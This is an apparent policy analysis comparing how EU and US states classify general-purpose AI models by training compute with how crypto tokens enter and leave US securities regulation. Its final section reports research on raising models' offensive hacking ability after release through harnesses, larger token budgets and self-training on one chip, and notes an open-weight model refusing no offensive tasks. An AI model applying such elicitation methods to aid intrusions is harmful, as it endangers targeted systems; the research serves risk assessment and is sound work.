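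The Commission has also looked for measures to use alongside compute. In October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published a set of external studies on how to classify models. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several benchmarks, such as graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics and programming. The benchmarks would be weighted using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds how the scores vary together. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score passed that of a reference model chosen by the authority. Another study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, explores ways to measure how widely people use a model.

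A benchmark score is closer to what the law is meant to regulate than a FLOP count is. But a provider doesn't know the score until training is finished, and can lower it by choosing weak test conditions. Models with similar general ability can also differ in dangerous abilities. For example, two models with equal mathematics scores may differ a good deal in how well they answer questions about pathogens.

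### Why compute, and where it goes wrong

Training compute has several advantages as a trigger. Developers know the figure early because they have to reserve the chips. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which the European Commission considers reasonably easy to estimate. Providers have little room to dispute it, compared with a label such as "advanced". Better-resourced developers have also tended to build the more capable models, so a compute threshold selects roughly the right companies.

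Providers can easily calculate the figure, but it is hard for anyone else to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the US has built an independent technical way to check reported compute or discover undisclosed training runs. When developers don't publish enough detail, outsiders have to infer the figure from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested its own method on models with known compute and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6×10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.0×10²⁴. With errors of that size, nobody outside the company could tell whether the invented model is above or below the threshold. The Commission can check much more reliably by demanding the company's records, but it has to suspect something first.

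The threshold is also inaccurate because training keeps getting more efficient. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. The EU's legislators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023. If that pace has continued since then, a developer could now match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of that time with less than 5×10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

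The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to GPT-4o's on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took roughly 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train. That estimate is inferred from benchmark scores, so the gap is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be almost four times too high for GPT-4o to fall below the threshold too. A regulator relying only on the presumption would have treated two similar products differently.

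Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a very large model that exceeds the compute threshold, then uses it to teach a small one that doesn't. The Commission has a practical reason for excluding the parent's compute from the small model's total, since many companies distil models they didn't build and can't know how much compute those took. But a company that distils its own model does know, so the Commission could require it to disclose the parent's compute separately without adding it to the total.

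Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts at a problem and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may need only 10²⁴ in one that uses far more computing on each answer. These figures are illustrative, and the ratio will vary by task. Thresholds that count only training don't count this additional computing. Epoch AI declined to estimate training compute for OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores because the scores partly reflect the computing those models use as they answer.

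Compute used to run a model is also easier to control than compute used to train it, at least while the provider hosts the model and can limit how long an anonymous user's request runs. This suggests requiring providers to test their models at the highest reasoning budget an attacker could use. For a hosted model, that is the highest budget the provider sells, and for downloadable weights it is the most the attacker's own chips can handle.

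The threshold can also catch models that pose no systemic risk. This error is less dangerous than missing a risky model, but it becomes more common over time. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or almost 100-fold in three years. A threshold that once caught only the leading models soon catches dozens of others. Their providers must then either accept the duties or prove that their models are exceptions, and the Commission's staff must review the evidence.

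### California's and New York's tests

Two US states have also written compute thresholds into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
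| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of the company | Irrelevant | Annual revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Does the developer's later training count? | Yes, under the Commission's guidelines | Yes, under the statute itself | As in California |
| Can a developer rebut the label? | Yes | No | No |
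| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes, by designation | No | No |

California uses a compute test to identify the models its law covers and a revenue test to identify the companies that must publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. The revenue test spares start-ups from paperwork designed for large companies, which can better afford the staff to do it.

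But revenue is a weak guide to danger. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything, and it would have fewer duties than a rival with an equally capable model. Compute spending would be a better test of whether a company can afford compliance, since a developer that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can pay for a safety team. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, took that approach. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, as well as models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause addressed the gap in the EU's counting rules.

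SB 53 states that the compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which removes the doubt that "prior to deployment" creates in the EU. Its weakness is that officials cannot correct a wrong result. For example, they could not bring in a model like DeepSeek-V3, which would fall far outside the definition. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

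### A fixed number or an open standard

The Howey test, by contrast, sets no numerical threshold, so a company learns for certain whether it has sold an investment contract only when a judge decides. Ripple found out in July 2023 that some of its XRP sales had broken the law, nearly ten years after the earliest of them. Howey's defenders would point out that its 1946 wording covered token sales without new legislation from Congress. A statute from that period that listed orange groves or set a minimum acreage would not have covered Telegram's token sale.

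The best argument for an open standard is that sellers can't get around it as easily as a numerical threshold. The company with 9×10²⁴ FLOP can stay under a threshold by stopping training, publishing a dataset or changing its assumptions, but none of these would let it escape a rule about dangerous abilities. An open standard also spares harmless cases that happen to be large, and it lets judges or officials look at the facts that matter instead of a proxy.

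The best argument for a numerical threshold is that developers can know in advance how to comply. They can plan their budgets, hire evaluators and notify the authorities before training starts, without guessing how a judge will rule years later. The threshold also applies equally to all companies, whether or not officials like them. In Howey, Justice Frankfurter worried that a flexible test would catch honest sellers, and a fixed threshold largely addresses that worry.

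The case for a numerical threshold is stronger for models than for tokens, because a refund can make up for a late decision about a token sale, but nothing comparable can bring back stolen weights. Rules for models therefore need to classify them before release, even if the classification is sometimes wrong, because a court applying a broad standard afterwards would be too late.

The AI Act combines a numerical threshold with an open standard. That is a better design than either California's or Howey's, but it depends on officials using both parts. They have to adjust the threshold through a delegated act, which can take effect only after Parliament and the member states have had three months to object. They also have to find and designate models below the threshold that meet the standard, and the providers of those models have no duty to come forward.

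The Commission could make both jobs easier by separating the duty to report from the duty to reduce risk. A low compute threshold, perhaps the present 10²⁵ or less, could decide who must send the Commission an estimate and some test results. Tests of dangerous abilities could then decide who must do the expensive work of reducing risk. Companies above the threshold would lose some privacy and a few days of staff time, which seems reasonable. One objection is that this moves the uncertainty to the tests, which developers would dispute as token issuers disputed Howey. But those disputes would at least happen before release, when the regulator has the data.

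## How a token enters and leaves securities regulation

A regulator that classifies something before release also needs a way to revise the classification. Securities law has had little practice at this because most financial instruments keep the same character. A share, for example, remains a security until the company dissolves. But a company may sell a token to pay for building a network, and once the network is finished, people may use the token only to pay fees. In *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), its proposed rules for token sales, the SEC concedes that its existing rules generally don't provide for this kind of change.

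### The DAO report and Hinman's speech

The SEC first set out how it would apply the Howey test to tokens in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software. In April and May 2016, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for Ether then worth about $150 million. Holders could vote on which projects to fund and would share in the returns. The German company Slock.it had written the code, and its founders had picked the "curators" who decided which proposals went to a vote. The SEC concluded that holders depended on Slock.it and the curators, because the holders were scattered, mostly anonymous and able to vote only on proposals the curators had approved. It therefore found that the tokens were securities, but it brought no charges.

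By then The DAO no longer existed. An attacker had diverted about a third of its Ether in June 2016, and the next month most participants in the Ethereum network adopted a change to the ledger that let holders get refunds. This did not change the SEC's conclusion, which concerned the sale. The report did not address what happens to a token's status once its promoters have finished their work or given up.

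William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, argued in a June 2018 speech that a token first sold as a security could, in some cases, later be sold outside securities law. Once a network was "sufficiently decentralized", he argued, buyers would no longer expect any particular group to do the essential work. Leaving aside Ether's original fundraising, he said that sales of Ether at the time were not securities transactions.

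Hinman's reasoning is attractive because disclosure rules exist to address the fact that a promoter knows things buyers don't. If there is no promoter, nobody has the inside knowledge or the job of writing it down. But Hinman gave no threshold, only a long list of questions, such as whether the promoter had kept a large stake, and he was speaking only for himself. Internal emails released in the Ripple case in 2023 showed that colleagues had warned him that his list went beyond Howey and could cause confusion.

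Even Ether was a debatable example. A small group of developers led the 2016 rewrite of Ethereum's ledger, which suggests that somebody was in charge. But they couldn't force anyone to go along, and the participants who refused kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce proposed a more definite procedure in 2020 and revised it in 2021. Issuers would have had three years to build a network. If they then thought the token no longer needed regulation, they would have filed an exit report that included an outside lawyer's analysis. The SEC never adopted the proposal. The Commission itself did not explain when an investment contract ends until March 2026, nearly eight years after Hinman's speech.

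### When the promises run out

Under Part IV.B of the March 2026 interpretation, what matters is still whether buyers reasonably expect the issuer to do the work it promised. The SEC and CFTC describe two ways that expectation can end, and leave room for others. They say little there about decentralisation as such.

An investment contract can end when the issuer keeps its promises. Suppose a company sells a token for a file-storage network and promises to decentralise the network, which it defines as having 30 independent firms run the servers. The contract can end when the thirtieth firm joins, even if most people in the industry would call 30 firms centralised, because the SEC looks at how the issuer defined the goal. The company can then continue upkeep without reviving the contract. But it should announce that it has finished, because if it delivers tokens without saying so, buyers may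 still reasonably expect more work, and the contract continues.

Judging issuers by their own definitions makes sense, since the contract consists of what they promised. But it also lets them choose how hard it will be to leave securities regulation. A company with an undemanding definition of decentralisation can leave early, and a buyer who sees the word without the definition may expect much more.

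The contract can end as soon as buyers receive their tokens, if the promised work is complete by then. Under the SEC's present view, Telegram could have announced on launch day that it had finished the work, and the agency might have accepted that later resales of Grams fell outside securities law. But a court that followed Judge Castel could still treat the first buyers as a channel for selling to the public, so relying on an immediate exit is risky for an issuer.

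An investment contract can also end because the issuer fails. The issuer may announce that it is abandoning the project, and the SEC expects the announcement to be unambiguous and to reach the market widely. Or the issuer may go so long without working on the project, or showing any sign that it will, that buyers stop expecting it to.

When a project collapses, its token leaves securities regulation. The rules would have little use by then, because no company would be doing work that it could report. The issuer remains liable after the contract ends for any sale it made without registration or an exemption, and the SEC and investors can still pursue it for misleading statements.

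Projects that teams abandon without an announcement are harder to deal with. The SEC doesn't say how much time must pass before a project counts as abandoned, so a token could trade for years while its status is in doubt. A team that has privately decided to quit may also sell its own holdings before it tells buyers.

### Resales and meme coins

Until the contract ends, resales are securities transactions too. This poses little risk to ordinary holders, because US law exempts most sales by people who aren't issuers, underwriters or dealers. Trading platforms face more risk. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the SEC's proposed rules build on the same view of secondary trading.

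A token can also change category without ever being a security. The SEC and CFTC give the example of a meme coin whose creator promises nothing, so there is no investment contract. If the coin later gains a function on a working network, it becomes a digital commodity.

But somebody has to give the coin that function, and the example doesn't say who. If volunteers do the work, the coin can go from collectible to commodity without securities law applying. If the creator publishes a detailed plan to build a network and sells more coins to pay for it, those sales probably involve an investment contract, though the earlier ones don't. The coins are interchangeable, so someone who buys one on an exchange the following week can't tell whether it was first sold before or after the plan came out. The interpretation's only guide is what that buyer would reasonably expect, which would probably mean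 that the investment contract covers all the coins.

### Rule 400 and Form TR

The SEC's Regulation Crypto Assets, proposed on 18 August 2026, includes a formal way for tokens to leave securities regulation, but most of the proposal concerns fundraising. According to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), it would create a "Startup Exemption" for sales of up to $5 million over four years and a "Fundraising Exemption" for larger sales of up to $75 million a year. Proposed Rule 400 would add a safe harbor for tokens that have separated from their investment contracts, and issuers could use it even if they had used neither exemption.

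The issuer would have to meet two conditions:

1. It has completed or permanently stopped all the essential work it promised, and it isn't making new promises of such work and doesn't intend to.
2. It has filed a transition report, Form TR, on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The form identifies the issuer, the contract and the token, certifies that the issuer has met the first condition, and gives an analysis to support this.

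The analysis has to be clear enough for a reasonable investor to see how the issuer reached its conclusion. This would be easier for issuers that had used an exemption, because they could go item by item through the description of their promises that they had already filed. Those using the Fundraising Exemption would also have reported their progress in half-yearly filings, and their duty to report would end when they filed Form TR.

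Form TR would be useful for failed projects as well as successful ones. A team that is giving up could file the form to say so. The filing would count as the public announcement that the March interpretation calls for, and would at least record when the project ended.

The SEC would not approve the form in advance. If the certification turned out to be wrong, even by honest mistake, the SEC could argue that the contract had never ended and that the registration rules had applied all along. The safe harbor also wouldn't stop anyone else from arguing that the token was still a security. For example, a buyer who lost money could sue an exchange, and the judge would apply the Howey test.

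A missing Form TR wouldn't prove that the contract still exists either, because a contract can end without one. For example, the issuer may have dissolved, leaving nobody to file.

The SEC asked the public whether a more objective standard would work better, and whether issuers should be able to certify without including their analysis. Dropping the analysis would be a mistake, because it is the only part of the form that outsiders can test, and an honest issuer could write it with little effort.

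States and watchdog groups asked the SEC to withdraw its crypto offering plan, while the industry supported it and wanted higher fundraising limits, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*. The comment file on the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* page includes a letter from three senators and shows that staff were still holding meetings about the proposal in November 2026. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December.

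### Exit by control in the CLARITY Act

Congress has been working on a different way for a token to leave securities regulation, which depends largely on who controls the network. The House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) in July 2025. The Senate's version failed a procedural vote on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026), so neither version is law.

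The House bill would move a token from the SEC's jurisdiction to the CFTC's once its network was certified as a "mature blockchain system", according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary in the legislative database Amendment. A system would be mature if no person or group under common control controlled it. Among other things, nobody could hold 20% or more of the voting power, and the issuer and its insiders together could not own 20% or more of the tokens. The network would also have to work, and its code would have to be open. A certification would take effect after 60 days unless the SEC rebutted it or took more time to review it.

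The Senate Banking Committee's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a 2026 substitute for the House text, separates the legal status of resales from the issuer's duty to keep the public informed, which Rule 400 treats as one issue. Sales of a "network token", meaning one that gets its value from the use of a network, by anyone other than the issuer would fall outside securities law from the start, so an exchange wouldn't have to work out whether the issuer's promises were still in effect. But if the token's value depended on the issuer's managerial work, the bill would call it an "ancillary asset", and the issuer would have to publish information every six months.

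The bill presumes that every network token is an ancillary asset. An issuer or an exchange could rebut the presumption by sending the SEC a certification with reasonable evidence. The certification would take effect after 60 days unless the SEC denied it. To do so, the SEC would have to give notice within 20 business days and take comments for ten days, and the commissioners themselves would have to vote. Issuers would be exempt from the disclosure duty if they raised $5 million or less in the first year or if average daily trading of their token in the US was $5 million or less.

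An issuer already inside the disclosure regime would need two certificates to leave it. One would state that the network isn't under "coordinated control". The SEC would write the rules for this, and the bill tells it to consider:

- whether the code is open;
- whether anyone can block users or has special privileges in the software;
- whether any person or group under common control has more than 49% of the tokens or votes;
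- whether anyone can change the network's rules alone;
- whether the mechanisms meant to give the token value are working yet.

In the other certificate, the issuer would have to state that neither it nor its insiders had done more than a nominal amount of managerial work in the past 180 days, that this work wasn't a primary factor in the token's value, and that it didn't expect to resume the work. It would also have to state that substantially all the important information was public. Each certificate would take effect after 90 days unless the SEC objected.

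The committee's bill explicitly provides for re-entry. If the issuer or an insider later did enough work to make the certificate untrue, that party would have to start reporting again and explain what had changed. The old certificate wouldn't count as false just because circumstances later changed. This is sensible, because otherwise an issuer might decide it was safer not to repair an ailing network.

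Senate Republicans kept this structure in their July text, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). They released a further 635-page revision two days before the vote (Ng, *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, 2026). The numbers here are the Banking Committee's and may have changed in that revision.

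| | SEC's proposed Rule 400 | House bill | Senate Banking Committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer must show | It has finished or abandoned the promised work | Nobody controls the network | Nobody controls the network, and the issuer and insiders have done almost no managerial work for 180 days |
| Ownership limit | None | Less than 20% | More than 49% is a sign of control |
| Review | None in advance; the SEC can dispute the filing later | 60 days, which the SEC can extend | 90 days for each certificate |

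Suppose a founder owns 30% of a network's tokens, each token carries one vote, and the company has kept every promise it made. The founder's stake doesn't matter under Rule 400, stops the network from being mature under the House bill, and falls below the Senate committee's threshold.

The right ownership threshold depends on how many other people vote. The founder with 30% wins any vote in which fewer than 43% of the other tokens take part. A holder with 49% would lose only if more than 96% of the other tokens voted the other way, which rarely happens. Even a holder just under the House limit would win whenever fewer than a quarter of the other tokens voted. The 49% figure is far too high as a test of practical control, though the SEC could set a stricter one in its rules, and the bill separately treats the power to change the network unilaterally as a sign of control. The House figure is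 better, but a holder well below it could still dominate a network where few people vote.

### Problems with leaving

Exchanges have to act on a token's exit from securities regulation without being able to verify it. An exchange can read Form TR and see whether the software works, but it can't see whether the issuer privately plans to do more. If the certification is wrong, the exchange may have hosted securities trades for months without registering. The SEC suggests that buyers who know about the exit could protect themselves by negotiating contracts with their sellers, but they can't realistically do that in anonymous trades on an exchange.

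The Senate committee's approach is better for exchanges, because their legal position wouldn't depend on the certificate. They could also file one themselves after checking public information about the issuer's work over the previous 180 days. The issuer would have to confirm that it wasn't withholding important information, unless it no longer could. This would help with dead projects, whose tokens can't leave securities regulation under Rule 400. The drawback is that buyers on an exchange would lose securities law protection even while the issuer was still making promises.

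Promises made after the exit also cause problems, because successful companies rarely stop making new plans. If the storage company files Form TR in June and sells tokens in September on the promise of a new video service, it has probably created a new investment contract. Rule 400 requires that the issuer not intend to make such promises when it files, but intentions are hard to prove and can change. The company could easily stay outside securities regulation by doing the new work without announcing it. The SEC would then have encouraged it to tell holders less about something that matters to them, just as the vagueness rule encourages issuers to say little before a sale.

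A test based on the issuer's work can also create bad incentives. In 2025 Miles Jennings of a16z crypto, a venture firm that invests in token projects, argued that the test had led companies to hand their work to nominally independent foundations so that their own efforts would look less essential. His firm stands to gain from a looser rule, but the incentive he describes is real. Under the Senate committee's text, a company that wanted to leave securities regulation would have to do almost nothing for six months, which could harm users if the network needed the company's engineers.

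Control is easier to check than promises because some of the evidence is on the ledger, but control can return. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the blogging network Steem, along with its large holding of the network's tokens. The elected operators who ran the ledger froze those tokens because they feared he would use them to take over. On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used their customers' tokens to help vote those operators out. Many users left and started a copy of the network called Hive. A certificate issued in January stating that no one controlled Steem might well have been accurate, but it would have been badly misleading by mid-March.

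The ledger records addresses, not owners, so a founder with 30% of the tokens could spread them over a hundred addresses. Five allies with 15% each may act together without a regulator being able to prove common control. The Senate committee's text also says that a decentralised governance system, such as a vote of token holders, doesn't count as a person or group. This protects networks that do govern themselves, but makes checking who wins the votes important. The committee's text would at least let the SEC require an independent party to verify the control certificate, which would be worth the expense for a large network.

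### Doing without Howey

Some of these problems arise because Howey depends on what buyers expect, and expectations don't change on a particular day. One answer is for Congress to remove Howey from crypto law. The SEC can't do that because the test comes from the Supreme Court.

People who want to replace the current test disagree about what should take its place. Lee Reiners, the Duke lecturer who criticised the Ripple ruling, told a Senate committee in 2023 that Congress should take crypto out of the legal definition of a commodity and treat it as a security under a special definition. Tokens would then remain securities permanently, and exchanges would know which rules applied to them. Jennings wants Congress to base the test on who has control instead of whose efforts matter. MiCA takes a third approach and requires a white paper for most public offers of ordinary tokens, whether or not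 buyers hope to profit from the issuer's work.

Reiners's rule is the simplest, but it would treat people who only want to pay a network fee as securities traders. MiCA's method handles these users better. But any replacement for Howey still needs a line between ordinary tokens and shares, and issuers will design tokens to fall just outside it. Attic's buybacks are an example, though Howey might still cover them.

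A reasonable compromise is to keep Howey for the issuer's own fundraising and use a more definite test for later trading and for deciding when reporting duties end. The Senate committee's text comes close to this. It would treat an issuer's paid sales of an ancillary asset as investment contracts by statute, so nobody would have to argue about Howey in those cases, and it would leave resales alone. Disputes would instead be about whether the token's value depends on the issuer's work, which is a narrower question but not always an easier one.

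### A life cycle that outsiders can check

These proposals suggest a general five-step procedure: something triggers the duties, the issuer keeps its information up to date, the issuer certifies that the reason for the duties no longer applies, someone can challenge that certification, and the duties return if the facts change. Outsiders can check some of these steps much more easily than others.

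| Step | Facts that outsiders can check | Facts that they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sales pages, white papers and public posts | Private promises to large buyers |
| Updates | Published code, and whether the promised features work | Money left, and whether the team is still working |
| Exit certificate | Token balances by address, voting records, and special powers written into the software | Who owns the addresses, side agreements, and plans for future work |
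| Challenge | The certificate and its supporting analysis | Internal records, unless the SEC demands them |
| Re-entry | New public promises, and sudden shifts in votes | Quiet work by insiders |

The exit certificate should depend as much as possible on facts in the middle column. An issuer could list every promise it made before its sales, link each one to working software or to a notice that it had abandoned the feature, and name the addresses that it and its insiders control. It would be much easier to prove that an address list was false than to prove that a statement of intent was. Anyone could then check those addresses against later votes. If insiders' voting power rose above the limit, the case could reopen automatically, without anyone having to admit a change of plan.

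The challenge step also needs a deadline. Rule 400 has none, so the SEC could reject a certificate years after people had relied on it. The Senate committee would give the SEC 90 days, after which it could act only on changed circumstances or misstatements. That is fairer to exchanges and holders, but a certificate would be approved if the SEC did not respond, and an agency that received 200 certificates in one month might let bad ones through. The agency could spend more time on tokens with many holders, where a mistake would affect more people.

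A regulator of AI models could copy most of this procedure. The AI Act already includes parts of it, since providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold and can ask every six months for a designated model to be reassessed. The exit condition wouldn't work for AI models, because a model keeps its abilities when its provider stops work on it. A model with downloadable weights may even become more dangerous once abandoned, because people will keep using and modifying it after the only company required to report on it has gone.

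## Capabilities that appear after a model is released

People can make an AI model more capable long after its provider has stopped working on it. They can write better instructions, connect it to tools, pay for more computing time, train it further or run many copies together. Tests before release measure what a model did in one set-up on one date, so a label based on them can become too lenient even if the provider does nothing.

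*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines capability elicitation as making a model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and capability creation as expanding the range of behaviour it can produce. The difference matters to regulators because more thorough testing at release can reveal abilities that nobody has elicited yet, but not abilities created later.

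Researchers have known for years that these gains can be large. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompting and tool use, raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Newer studies make it clearer which gains a careful tester could have predicted.

### Better prompts and tools

The software around a model, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, writes its prompts, manages its memory and runs its tools. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite harnesses and keep the versions that scored well, without changing the models' weights. They then ran each task up to 128 times to see whether the new harnesses let the models solve more tasks or only solve the same ones more often.

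On LawBench, where a model has to name the criminal charges that fit a case, the new harness raised the single-attempt success rate of a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 25 percentage points. That put it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the old harness. But with 64 attempts per task, the small model's gain shrank to 3 points and the large model was ahead again. The small model had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once with the old harness. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and seven others.

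Most of the LawBench gain therefore came from elicitation, and a tester who allowed 64 attempts would have predicted it. When the model could look things up, repeated attempts with the old harness missed some of the gain. For one question about a film producer, the old harness repeated the question as its second search, and the model never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the person it had just identified, and the model answered correctly 122 times. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

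Elicitation with a harness adds real danger even if it only makes the model more reliable, because some attackers get only one try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from targets that change after each attempt, such as a login page that locks the account. An attacker can use a model that succeeds once in 60 tries against the first kind, but needs a reliable model against the second.

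Older models may gain the most from better scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's published scores on software tasks range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is only 73.2% to 77.6%, though it combines scores from two models.

Stronger models can also build tools for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), these tools helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. Part of the gain came from a weakness in one benchmark, whose questions had a structure that the tool-building models found and could turn into rules. Even so, one company's new model can make another company's old model more useful, and the old model's provider may not know about it.

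### Longer runs and late discoveries

A model that works on a problem for longer can try more approaches and correct more mistakes. Testers usually limit this work by capping the number of text tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes (unrelated to crypto tokens). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined what testers miss because of these caps. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with limits of 5 million to 30 million text tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They also reused AISI's data on hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

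The gains varied by field. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when models could use 10 million text tokens instead of 1 million. On medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million text tokens or more. AISI also estimates the longest task the best models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million text tokens increased that estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

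In these hacking tests, the software showed the models whether they had succeeded. That is fairly realistic, because a real attacker also knows when a break-in has worked. Such tests would be a poor guide to fields where results take weeks, such as laboratory biology.

A low cap on text tokens can also hide an ability that a model already has. AISI built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI and the security firm Irregular gave older models larger budgets, those models did better too, though newer ones gained more. A regulator who relied on the original low-budget scores would have underestimated all of them.

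Tests can also be too easy. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the short-task suite every time, even with the low cap, so the suite couldn't measure how much more the model could do.

A regulator should therefore ask providers for a curve showing how results change with the budget, and treat the score as a minimum if the curve is still rising when the test ends. The curve would also help the regulator foresee which abilities of old models will become affordable, since a run that costs too much for most criminals this year may be cheap in two years.

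### Further training

Developers can improve a model substantially by continuing to train it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both models use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". AISI saw a similar improvement in a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and another simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. AISI doesn't explain what Anthropic had changed between versions.

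Outsiders can do the same with an open-weight model, and they don't need much equipment. Wei and colleagues gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip and an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. The attacker could use any of five methods:

- repeating failed attempts;
- allowing more steps per attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own prompts;
- having it redesign its own workflow;
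- training it further on its own successful solutions.

The attacker had no other model and no outside advice. In the best results, the model's score on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The puzzles come from a competition for high-school students, and only 36 were in the test set, so the study shows that an attacker can improve a model with few resources, but not that a similar attacker could break into a bank's computer systems.

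Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is easy to recognise. If a program reveals a hidden password, the attacker knows it worked and can use it as a training example without an expert grading it.

### Teams of agents

People can also combine copies of a model into a team, with some planning, some working and some checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Each set-up had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

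Teams of agents ranged from 81% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that a coordinator could divide into parts, to 70% worse, on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Agents working independently also passed on far more errors than agents with a coordinator who checked their work. Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 validation cases.

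Teams therefore mostly help with tasks that a single agent often fails, and only if the work divides easily, so they are not a general way to make models more dangerous. The equal-budget design makes the comparison fair but less relevant to an attacker who can afford to run a hundred agents. Such an attacker could try a hundred separate targets at once, which needs little coordination.

### How long a guarded capability stays guarded

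A developer that hosts its own model can limit some of these gains, but it can't stop another developer from releasing a model with the same abilities. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rated GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, as equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The average lag in general abilities was four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

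AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar gap for GLM-5.2. The model matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one almost seven months older on longer simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Epoch AI's figure concerns a different model and different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has widened again.

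Open-weight models also tend to have weaker safeguards. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Guarding the best closed models still has some value, though some commentators see little point in it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote that open models had made the argument about who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos irrelevant. But GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump in hacking ability. Six months is also long enough for many organisations to fix their most serious weaknesses, if somebody tells them which abilities are coming.

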